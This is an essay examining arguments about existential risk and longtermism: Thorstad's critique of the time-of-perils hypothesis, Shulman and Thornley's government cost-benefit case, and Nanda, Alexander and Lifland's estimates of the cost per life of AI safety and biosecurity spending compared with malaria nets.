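Pessimists usually say that risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Technology will presumably become more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. As Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, the hypothesis requires risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay there, without any new invention bringing the danger back. (The fall from 20 to 0.01 percent in the example is a little over three.)

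Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to control its technology. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. He takes political unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, which Thorstad thinks is far too small a change. However, this figure measures how much more reason the country's government would have to act, and the risk could fall by a larger or smaller factor.

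Thorstad considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while pessimists mostly fear new technologies. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could send one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, but each country has a reason to leave the expense of protecting the world to others.

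Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic that had killed everyone on Earth. Settlements in distant star systems might be safe, but he expects these to take many millennia.

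Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. He says it raises too many questions to settle in the same paper. This is a serious gap, because some of his critics rely on that possibility.

### Background risk and future population

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad looks for similar errors in published calculations. Bostrom, for example, claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Thorstad objects that Bostrom treats a cut in the total risk over a billion years as a small cut in the risk people face now. Making this century slightly safer secures those lives only if the centuries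 after it are almost free of risk.

Thorstad also accuses researchers of ignoring background risk, meaning all the other ways humanity could die out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent of its size. In one of their models, that risk is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100, so biosecurity looks better.

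The working-paper version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), recalculates the cost with a total risk of 20 percent per century and assumes that the spending affects only this century. Each year of life then costs between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 percent, it still costs $1,800 to $5,000. But if the total risk fell to 0.01 percent after this century, the cost would return to $18 to $50, so this objection also depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true.

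Thorstad's remaining charge, which doesn't depend on later risk, is that longtermists often estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 for AI safety would then save about 0.03 future lives, hardly more than the same amount spent on bed nets. But a projection that holds fertility constant for millennia is itself very speculative. If there were even a 1 percent chance of reaching 100 trillion lives, the figure would be at least one life per $100.

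### A small chance of lasting safety

Thorstad concludes that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive. That isn't enough to remove the hypothesis from an expected value calculation, because an unlikely outcome can still contribute most of the value. Suppose there is some chance that the risk drops to 0.01 percent after this century and that it otherwise stays at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains:

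| Chance that the risk drops | Gain in centuries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 |

If the hypothesis has a 10 percent chance of being true, the expected gain is a tenth of the 200 centuries, or 20 centuries, which is still 200 times the gain in the simple model. The hypothesis adds more than the simple model's gain unless its chance of being true is about one in 2,000 or lower.

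The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 percent chance that it gets there without dying of something else first, then averting a catastrophe is about a hundredth as valuable as it would be if it guaranteed lasting safety. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a factor of 100 hardly matters when the future might contain 10⁵² people.

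A chance of lasting safety matters more with smaller populations. In the biosecurity example, a 10 percent chance lowers the cost to between $180 and $500 per year of life, but biosecurity spending is still less cost-effective than global health spending. With the same chance, AI safety would save about ten lives per $100 on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, 400 times as many as bed nets. The reply therefore works for AI safety spending, which is assumed to reduce risk more, but not for biosecurity spending.

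Nobody has good evidence for the 10 percent. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a probability close to zero would be hard to justify, while Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence before anyone gives it much weight. The model shows how far apart their probabilities must be to affect a decision, but not who is right.

### How humanity might become safe

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that very advanced AI could almost eliminate the possibility of extinction for billions of years. A commenter on the post pointed out that this changes the argument, which was originally that dangerous technology could prevent an enormous future. The revised argument also requires a technology powerful enough to remove every other danger, and people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept it.

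A more modest version holds that AI is a one-off danger that won't return if humanity survives its arrival. Suppose half of a 20 percent risk comes from AI and disappears after this century, while the other 10 percent remains in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth ten centuries instead of five, and cutting this century's total risk by a tenth gains 0.2 of a century. That is only twice the gain if the AI risk persisted, because the other risks remain.

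Space settlement could reduce many dangers at once. Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) criticised Thorstad's treatment of it, though Rendall agreed that reducing one risk won't solve the problem. Another commenter on *Contra Thorstad* argued that once a civilisation has spread over several star systems, it soon has only a negligible chance of being wiped out entirely.

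How much settlement helps depends on how soon it makes humanity safe. If the risk is 20 percent per century until then, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains three centuries when safety takes 20 centuries to arrive, but only a tenth of a century when it takes 50. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the same cut gains about six centuries even with a 50-century wait. Settlement is therefore a good reply for someone who thinks the risk is already fairly low, but it works poorly for anyone who accepts Ord's figures.

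Stable institutions could also keep the risk down. If the risk starts at 20 percent per century, an institution would have to hold it at about 0.5 percent in every century from now on to gain 200 centuries. A world government might conceivably do this, but a treaty that lasts a few hundred years would achieve only a small part of that gain.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the future could be immensely valuable even if it is short. Suppose every century after this one were worth 1,000 times as much as the present one, perhaps because of vast numbers of happy digital minds. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add as much value as 80 centuries like the present one. If the jump in value came ten centuries later, the gain would fall to about nine. This reply doesn't require lasting safety, but it relies on an equally speculative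 claim about technology.

### If the annual risk is lower

The constant risk may be much lower than the risk in Thorstad's example. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, or roughly 10 percent per century. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that this was at least ten times too high.

In the simple model, assuming a risk of 1 percent per century instead of 10 percent doesn't change the value of cutting the risk by a fixed fraction, which is f × v in both cases. The gain is ten times as large only if a given sum removes the same number of percentage points at either level. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should value survival at about 55 centuries, the average of 10 and 100, as if the risk were 1.8 percent. This reply recovers a useful amount of value, but anyone who relies on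 it can't also say that humanity has a one-in-six chance of catastrophe this century, unless they assume a time of perils again.

### Several concessions at once

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that audiences usually answer his objections one at a time. They accept that he may be right about population, or about later risk, but say the case for longtermism is strong enough to hold even if the estimated value falls by a few orders of magnitude. He replies that it may not hold when all the reductions are combined.

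Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate already assumes a 10 percent chance of lasting safety, which cuts AI safety's lead over bed nets from a factor of 4,000 to about 400. If the dangerous period also lasts ten centuries, with a 20 percent risk of extinction in each, the factor falls to about 55. If future populations are also a tenth as large as assumed, it falls below six, and if the spending is a tenth as effective as well, AI safety does only about half as much good as bed nets.

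The same four changes would leave AI safety billions of times better than nets on the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. Thorstad's strategy therefore succeeds against longtermists who count only a future on Earth. If they also count a small chance of settling the galaxy, he has to show that this chance is far smaller than they think, or that it shouldn't guide their choice.

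## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument for governments

Thorstad's objections don't apply to a case based on present people's interests. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a case of this kind. Their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* applies the test that US officials use for road-safety rules to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the US government should spend far more on all three, even if future generations don't matter. (Shulman and Thornley's 2024 working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.)

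### The value of a statistical life

To compare lives saved with dollars spent, officials use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million. This isn't the price of any particular person's life, and few people would accept that sum in exchange for certain death.

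Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

The $11.8 million in the example was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. A $50 million crash barrier that prevented five deaths would pass the test at the main figure, with benefits of $59 million, but fail at the low one. The figure rises with prices and incomes. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

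Officials also discount future costs and benefits. The White House office that reviews federal regulations tells agencies to use annual rates of both 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today.

### The risks

Shulman and Thornley define a "global catastrophe" as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord they take probabilities for the next hundred years of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. The nuclear figure is far above Ord's one in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, because they need the chance of mass death, whether or not survivors could rebuild.

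If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 percent. If that risk is spread evenly over ten decades, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would have a five-in-nine chance of killing the average American. After a small adjustment for people who would die of something else first, each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

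Some of these steps are uncertain. The 5 percent for nuclear war counts only if such a war would kill five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke had cooled the climate. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than some researchers do, though he and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions. Ord's 10 percent for AI includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which might not involve five billion deaths. His 3 percent for engineered pandemics, however, may understate the risk because it leaves out those that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the danger from AI and pandemics may be greater in later decades than in this one.

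### The measures and their cost

The proposed package would run for ten years:

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment, laboratory safety and other biodefence in President Biden's 2023 budget request, extended to a decade | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
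| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Steps against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and work on AI governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. About 94 percent of the itemised cost is for pandemics and only 3 percent is for AI, so a reader has to look at AI spending separately to know whether it passes the test.

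### The calculation

Their main calculation uses deliberately cautious figures:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000.
2. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
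5. If the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Around 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, or 1.3 times the cost. The calculation leaves out benefits to people in other countries and the value of preventing disasters that kill fewer than five billion people.

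Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. If they also use the $11.8 million figure and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for the pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 percent a year. Cutting this to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. The measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves even if they prevented nothing worse than another Covid. This relies on a guess that the measures would stop one such pandemic in five, but it doesn't require an estimate of the chance that five billion people will die. There is no equivalent argument for AI, because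 there are no past AI disasters from which to estimate a frequency.

### Halving the inputs

Halving one number at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| Change | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Reduction in risk halved, to 0.05 percentage points | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| Value of a statistical life halved, to $3.5 million | $323 billion | $0.80 |
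| Discount rate halved, to 3.5 percent | $900 billion | $2.25 |
| Total risk halved, same reduction in percentage points | $646 billion | $1.60 |

The package fails the cost-benefit test if either the reduction in risk or the value of a life is halved. But agencies can draw on decades of research to set the value of a life, and $7 million is already about half the department's current figure. The estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points has no comparable support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar". The thought experiment clarifies what the estimate means but gives no evidence for it.

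The total risk of 17 percent matters only because it makes the assumed reduction easier to believe, and it doesn't enter the calculation. If the risk this decade is 1.85 percent, the package has to remove about a twentieth of it. A sceptic who puts the risk at a tenth of that would have to believe the package removes more than half, which is much harder to accept.

With the current $14.2 million figure, the package would still pass the cost-benefit test if it lowered the risk by only 0.03 percentage points, although its costs will also have risen since 2021. The result is less fragile than it looks from the table, but someone who thinks the measures would achieve a tenth of the risk reduction Shulman and Thornley assume should still reject the package as a whole.

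The AI spending needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it because it is so cheap. On the cautious figures, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk this decade by about 1.5 in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that each $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. At that rate, $10 billion would lower it by more than six times the amount needed. However, their figure covers a whole century, and if only a tenth of the effect came in this decade, the decade's benefits wouldn't cover the cost.

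*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a similar method to justify spending much more. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its annual output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 percent of output on AI risk every year is worthwhile even without counting future generations. In the United States, that would be hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion. Jones's result also depends on how effective the spending is, so it is not independent evidence that spending works.

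### The overshoot argument

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't use the best-known longtermist argument, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They object that it "overshoots" because it would justify not only more spending to prevent catastrophes, but also extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk.

Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against combining their own estimates of the benefits with the spending thresholds that governments use. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, for example, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation. An official who valued each life at $7 million would approve spending up to $700 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year.

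Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it acted on strong longtermism. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build colonies deep underground, whose residents would be permanently isolated and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of new cures. They call such a programme "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and stay in power.

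Shulman and Thornley believe longtermists would lose little by settling for a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because the best ways to reduce existential risk also save present lives cheaply enough to pass a standard cost-benefit test. They also expect further measures to reduce the risk by less once the best ones are in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the chance of an escape removes half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the chance of destruction, the same safer research removes only a quarter of a point.

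The example shows returns falling, but it can't show how far they fall in reality. Shulman and Thornley say an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist one, but they estimate neither reduction. The two policies would also rank some dangers differently. A strong longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, because a nuclear war is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity's prospects.

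They also argue that their policy is politically realistic because it extends a test that agencies already use. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules for ignoring the results. But an agency can change which benefits it counts. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped, for now, putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the agency thought the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. Officials who find the evidence on air pollution too uncertain would have far stronger grounds for rejecting a guess about averted AI disasters.

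### Altruistic willingness to pay

Some measures would greatly improve humanity's long-term prospects but do very little for people now alive. The main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save only a tiny share of the present population, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. But if its occupants did eventually rebuild, it would have prevented an existential catastrophe.

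Shulman and Thornley would let governments count citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, meaning what people would give to uphold their moral commitments, when deciding whether to fund refuges. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who want regulators to count such commitments as benefits. The idea has precedents in US law. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. A federal appeals court also rejected a method of measuring environmental damage because the method ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

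If Americans are willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough to build extensive refuges. On their figures, AI safety research and pandemic detection already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test without counting this willingness to pay.

The $5 figure is only an illustration. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic partly because of the survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which more people judged extinction uniquely bad once they had thought about the long-term future. But respondents didn't have to pay anything to give that answer, and many of them might not want to pay for a bunker.

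A general worry about counting altruism in cost-benefit analysis is that it could lead to too much spending. People who care about their neighbours care about the taxes their neighbours pay as well as the benefits they receive, so an analysis shouldn't count only the benefits. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't pay for the refuges, so the analysis leaves out no costs to them.

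Shulman and Thornley think longtermists are free to try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the future, and that governments should then spend what citizens are willing to give. But in their view, longtermists shouldn't press governments to go further, even in private. If people feared that longtermists would use public office to impose heavy burdens on them, they might shut longtermists out of politics altogether, which would be worse for both present and future people.

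### Ord's objections

In an online discussion of a draft, Toby Ord agreed that concern for present people could justify substantial spending, but doubted that the cautious calculation was strong enough. He argued that a government can buy the measures separately, so if the whole package only just passes a cost-benefit test, some of its parts probably fail, and officials would fund a smaller package. He also thought that officials would be reluctant to approve such a large sum on speculative estimates.

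The case is weaker still in smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of the population of the United States, and Ord thought its government also valued a life about a fifth as highly. The same package would therefore bring Britain about a twenty-fifth of the benefit. Even on Shulman and Thornley's most favourable figures, which put the benefit to the United States at just over 20 times the cost, the benefit to Britain would be slightly less than the cost if it paid for the whole package alone.

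Thornley replied that he and Shulman had chosen every input cautiously, and that each measure might well pass the cost-benefit test on more reasonable figures. He later added the higher estimates to the chapter. Countries could also share the cost, but Ord pointed out that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when everyone would benefit. The argument is therefore less simple than it first appears if it depends on a treaty.

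Ord also rejected the claim that longtermism overshoots. Many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice. Someone might feel bound to preserve what 10,000 generations have handed down, or might give future people equal weight and still believe in limits on what a state can demand of its citizens. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested multiplying the world's tiny spending on existential risk by at least 100, and perhaps eventually raising it to 1 percent of world output. Thornley accepted that these views don't overshoot and said the objection applied only to the argument from the enormous number of future lives. But he thought a government couldn't use the alternatives to work out how much $1 billion must lower the risk to be worth spending. Cost-benefit analysis provides that threshold, though officials still have to guess whether a measure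 meets it.

Ord also questioned the phrase "democratically unacceptable," arguing that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley replied that he objected to governments imposing costs far beyond what citizens would willingly pay, not to speaking up for future people.

Ord's remaining complaint was that civil servants may have to follow cost-benefit tests, but such tests bore many voters and politicians and repel others, while an appeal to future generations can move them. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a criterion for what governments should fund, and that campaigners could use longtermist arguments to win support for measures that meet it. Ord said this left them not far apart. Thornley's reply is a good answer to the complaint about persuasion, but it doesn't help with the estimate of how much the measures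 reduce the risk.

### What a government's test leaves open for donors

A government can approve a measure that saves lives at $6 million each, because its citizens value their own safety at more than that. A private donor who wants to save as many lives as possible anywhere in the world has cheaper options. The package would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, roughly 20 times the cost of preventing a death with malaria nets. At the higher estimate of 0.5 percentage points, each life would still cost $16,000. The AI measures might do much better on their own, but Shulman and Thornley give no separate estimate for them.

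The donor with $1 million might do better to pay for advocacy, in the hope that the government funds the package. If we ignore what else the government would have done with the $400 billion, a one-in-20,000 chance of success would save about as many lives in expectation as the nets. The cost-benefit calculation can show that the government ought to fund the package, but not how likely another $1 million of advocacy is to persuade it.

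## Nanda and Alexander's short argument and the dispute over donors' money

Shulman and Thornley wanted governments to justify spending on catastrophic risks without appealing to future generations. In 2022 several writers suggested doing the same when talking to individuals about their careers and donations. They thought people could see AI risk as a priority without any moral philosophy, because an AI catastrophe might kill everyone within a few decades. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated what it might cost to save a present life by reducing existential risk. He concluded that the case for donating to this work may depend on future people.

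### Nanda's two probabilities

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the company Anthropic, set out the short argument in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and "x-risk" is existential risk. The argument needs at least one of two claims:

- AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in Nanda's lifetime.
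- Engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1 percent chance of doing so.

Nanda argues that these claims justify working on the two risks under "most reasonable moral views". He mostly has human extinction in mind. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths in expectation, and a 0.1 percent chance means eight million.

His moral views are far from those of Greaves and MacAskill. He is very sceptical of the utilitarian theory that adding happy people always makes the world better, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and cares more about people now alive than about distant generations. He says these disagreements have almost no effect on what he does, so he sees no reason to begin with them, since each extra claim in an argument is another point where a listener may give up.

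Nanda calls these probabilities "really weird claims" and thinks newcomers are right to be sceptical at first. He means both figures as lower bounds, and his own estimate for AI is 10 to 20 percent. For pandemics, he asks readers to imagine Covid-19 with the death rate of smallpox, about 30 percent, and notes that some companies that make DNA to order might agree to print a smallpox virus. He admits he has thought much less about pandemics than about AI and finds it harder to see how a pandemic could kill everyone.

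The argument also assumes that it makes sense to spend heavily on preventing a disaster that may never come. Nanda considers this a weaker assumption than the rule that people should maximise expected value. Someone who rejects that rule still wants bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

Nanda accepts that a reasonable person could agree with all this and still think global poverty, factory farming or climate change is a bigger problem. This concession matters a great deal to donors, because comparing causes depends on how much the next dollar reduces the risk, and neither of his claims includes an estimate of this.

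### Alexander's and Yglesias's versions

The blogger Scott Alexander makes much the same argument more bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He points out that unaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50 and everyone they know. He finds it odd to start instead by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He thinks philosophers who are motivated by longtermism should say so. With everyone else he prefers to talk about existential risk, because the conversation then turns to whether the danger is real.

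Alexander also claims that longtermists rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful people who care only about the next century. To show a disagreement, he has to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much rather take the chance of preventing the war. Alexander doubts that anyone will ever face this choice, since nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty.

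The choice between malaria nets and AI safety research is more realistic, and Alexander considers a version of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 7,000 people in expectation. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost around $30 million. Alexander thinks $30 million spent on existential risk could "probably do much better" than a one-in-a-million reduction. His claim that the two groups agree about donations depends on that guess.

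The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that the real disagreement is about facts. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), he imagines that someone running a mosquito-net programme discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within a few decades. That person would have to convince others that the parasite existed, but not of any general philosophy. Yglesias thinks the same is true of AI. The claim that current research could lead to extinction within 20 to 40 years is highly controversial, but adding that we should try to stop this from happening doesn't make it more controversial.

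The parasite analogy works well for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. It is less helpful to someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and has to choose between funding research and funding bed nets, because they may accept the danger and still doubt that their money would reduce it enough.

### What reducing risk might cost per life

Lifland was suspicious of the claim that people who count future generations and people who ignore them should arrive at the same priority. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), he estimated costs for a donor who gives future people no weight at all:

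| Use of the money | Main assumption | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as effective as global health | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | A hundredth of the cost implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate | $1,000 |
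| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills five billion | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

In the first row, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives in expectation. The cost per life saved is therefore $125 if the reduction costs $100 million and $1,250 if it costs $1 billion.

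On these figures AI safety is 12 times as cost-effective as nets, so our donor's $1 million would save about 2,700 lives instead of 220. Lifland still describes the options as roughly equal, because he thinks many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. His table shows that AI safety's lead is small compared with the possible error, not that a donor who ignores future people should buy nets.

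The AI figure is based on 80,000 Hours' estimate, published several years earlier, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 percent. Lifland had to guess how long the spending would last, and chose 30 years. He also had to guess whether 1 percent meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, and chose a hundredth. A full point would have lowered the cost from $375 to $37.50. He suspects that 80,000 Hours was, if anything, too optimistic. He also doubts the more optimistic estimates from people who work on AI risk, since believing that their work is effective may help them stay motivated.

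The pandemic and nuclear rows are inconsistent. Lifland says he assumes that nuclear risk is as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but his $25 billion nuclear figure is ten times what his pandemic figure implies for the same proportional cut. If both rows used the same assumption, preventing nuclear war would cost $125 per life and tie for the cheapest option in the table, so donors have little reason to rely on the order of the rows.

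Lifland's model can also be used to test Nanda's two minimum probabilities, with its other assumptions unchanged. If the risk from AI is 1 percent instead of 10, saving a life costs $3,750, only slightly less than with nets. If the risk from engineered pandemics is 0.1 percent instead of 3, saving a life costs about $30,000, far more than with nets. So even before any correction, Nanda's minimum for AI barely passes the cause comparison and his minimum for pandemics fails it. However, pandemic work also reduces the danger from smaller and much more likely outbreaks, which is one reason Lifland gives for choosing such an optimistic figure.

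He also answers Alexander's guess about the $30 million. A one-in-a-million reduction for $30 million is the same rate as 0.01 percentage points for $3 billion. That is only three times the upper price in the first row, and an estimate this rough could easily be wrong by that much.

The animal welfare row may matter most to donors who care about farmed animals but not about future people. The $450 figure in that row is based on the assumption that an animal's moral importance depends on how many neurons it has. A commenter on Lifland's post thought this was close to the most pessimistic plausible assumption, and that work against factory farming could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as reducing existential risk. For these donors, the main alternative to AI safety is probably animal welfare work rather than bed nets.

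### A threshold is not an estimate

The first row's range of $100 million to $1 billion has a more basic problem. Lifland took it from a proposal by a researcher known online as Linch about how much effective altruists should be willing to pay to cut risk by 0.01 percentage points. Another commenter objected that this was a proposed funding threshold, not an estimate of what any project achieves. Similarly, a proposal that GiveWell fund only charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that such charities exist.

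The objection is right, so the row is not evidence about cost. Linch replied that he set the threshold by considering how much money was available for reducing existential risk and how best to divide it. He had in mind donors who care about the long term, but he thought the projects might still save present lives more cheaply than global health charities do. He also acknowledged that GiveWell's estimates come from years of dedicated work, whereas much of his own thinking came from one afternoon and a few less careful days afterwards.

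Some of the projects the threshold was based on, such as refuges, wouldn't save eight billion people even if they worked. Lifland added a note accepting that the cost per life should therefore be moderately higher. The adjustment matters less for AI, where Linch expected either nearly everybody or nearly nobody to die.

The table didn't persuade funders either. In a Twitter discussion, Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind what was then Open Philanthropy, said that being only 4 to 20 times better than the alternative was hardly a decisive argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI there, thought, given the projects that needed money, that AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than the 80,000 Hours estimate implied.

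### Diminishing returns

Even an accurate figure for past spending would not show how much good the next dollar would do. A commenter who had written about these costs in an 80,000 Hours newsletter guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would do a great deal of good, but expected others to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, whatever any single donor did. If large funders will pay for the best projects anyway, a donor who funds one of them mainly frees money for a less valuable project. The commenter put the returns on such projects at 10 to 100 times lower than on the first $1 billion.

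That would raise Lifland's $375 for AI safety to between $3,750 and $37,500. Research would still be slightly cheaper than nets at the lower end, but would cost eight times as much at the upper end.

The newsletter had reached a similar result by working from a break-even cost. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities if it cost less than $234 billion. The first point might cost $10 billion, which would make it about 20 times as cost-effective as those charities. Another point might cost more than $100 billion, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective.

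Lifland agreed that returns would probably fall but wasn't sure how quickly. He thought researchers understood AI safety so poorly that there might be no easy successes to use up, and that the first $100 million might even have had increasing returns. His best guess was that returns are *logarithmic*, meaning each doubling of total spending achieves the same reduction in risk. The cost of saving a life then rises in proportion to what the field has already spent. If it is $375 when the total reaches $1 billion, it is $3,750 at $10 billion, and research becomes less cost-effective than nets at about $12 billion.

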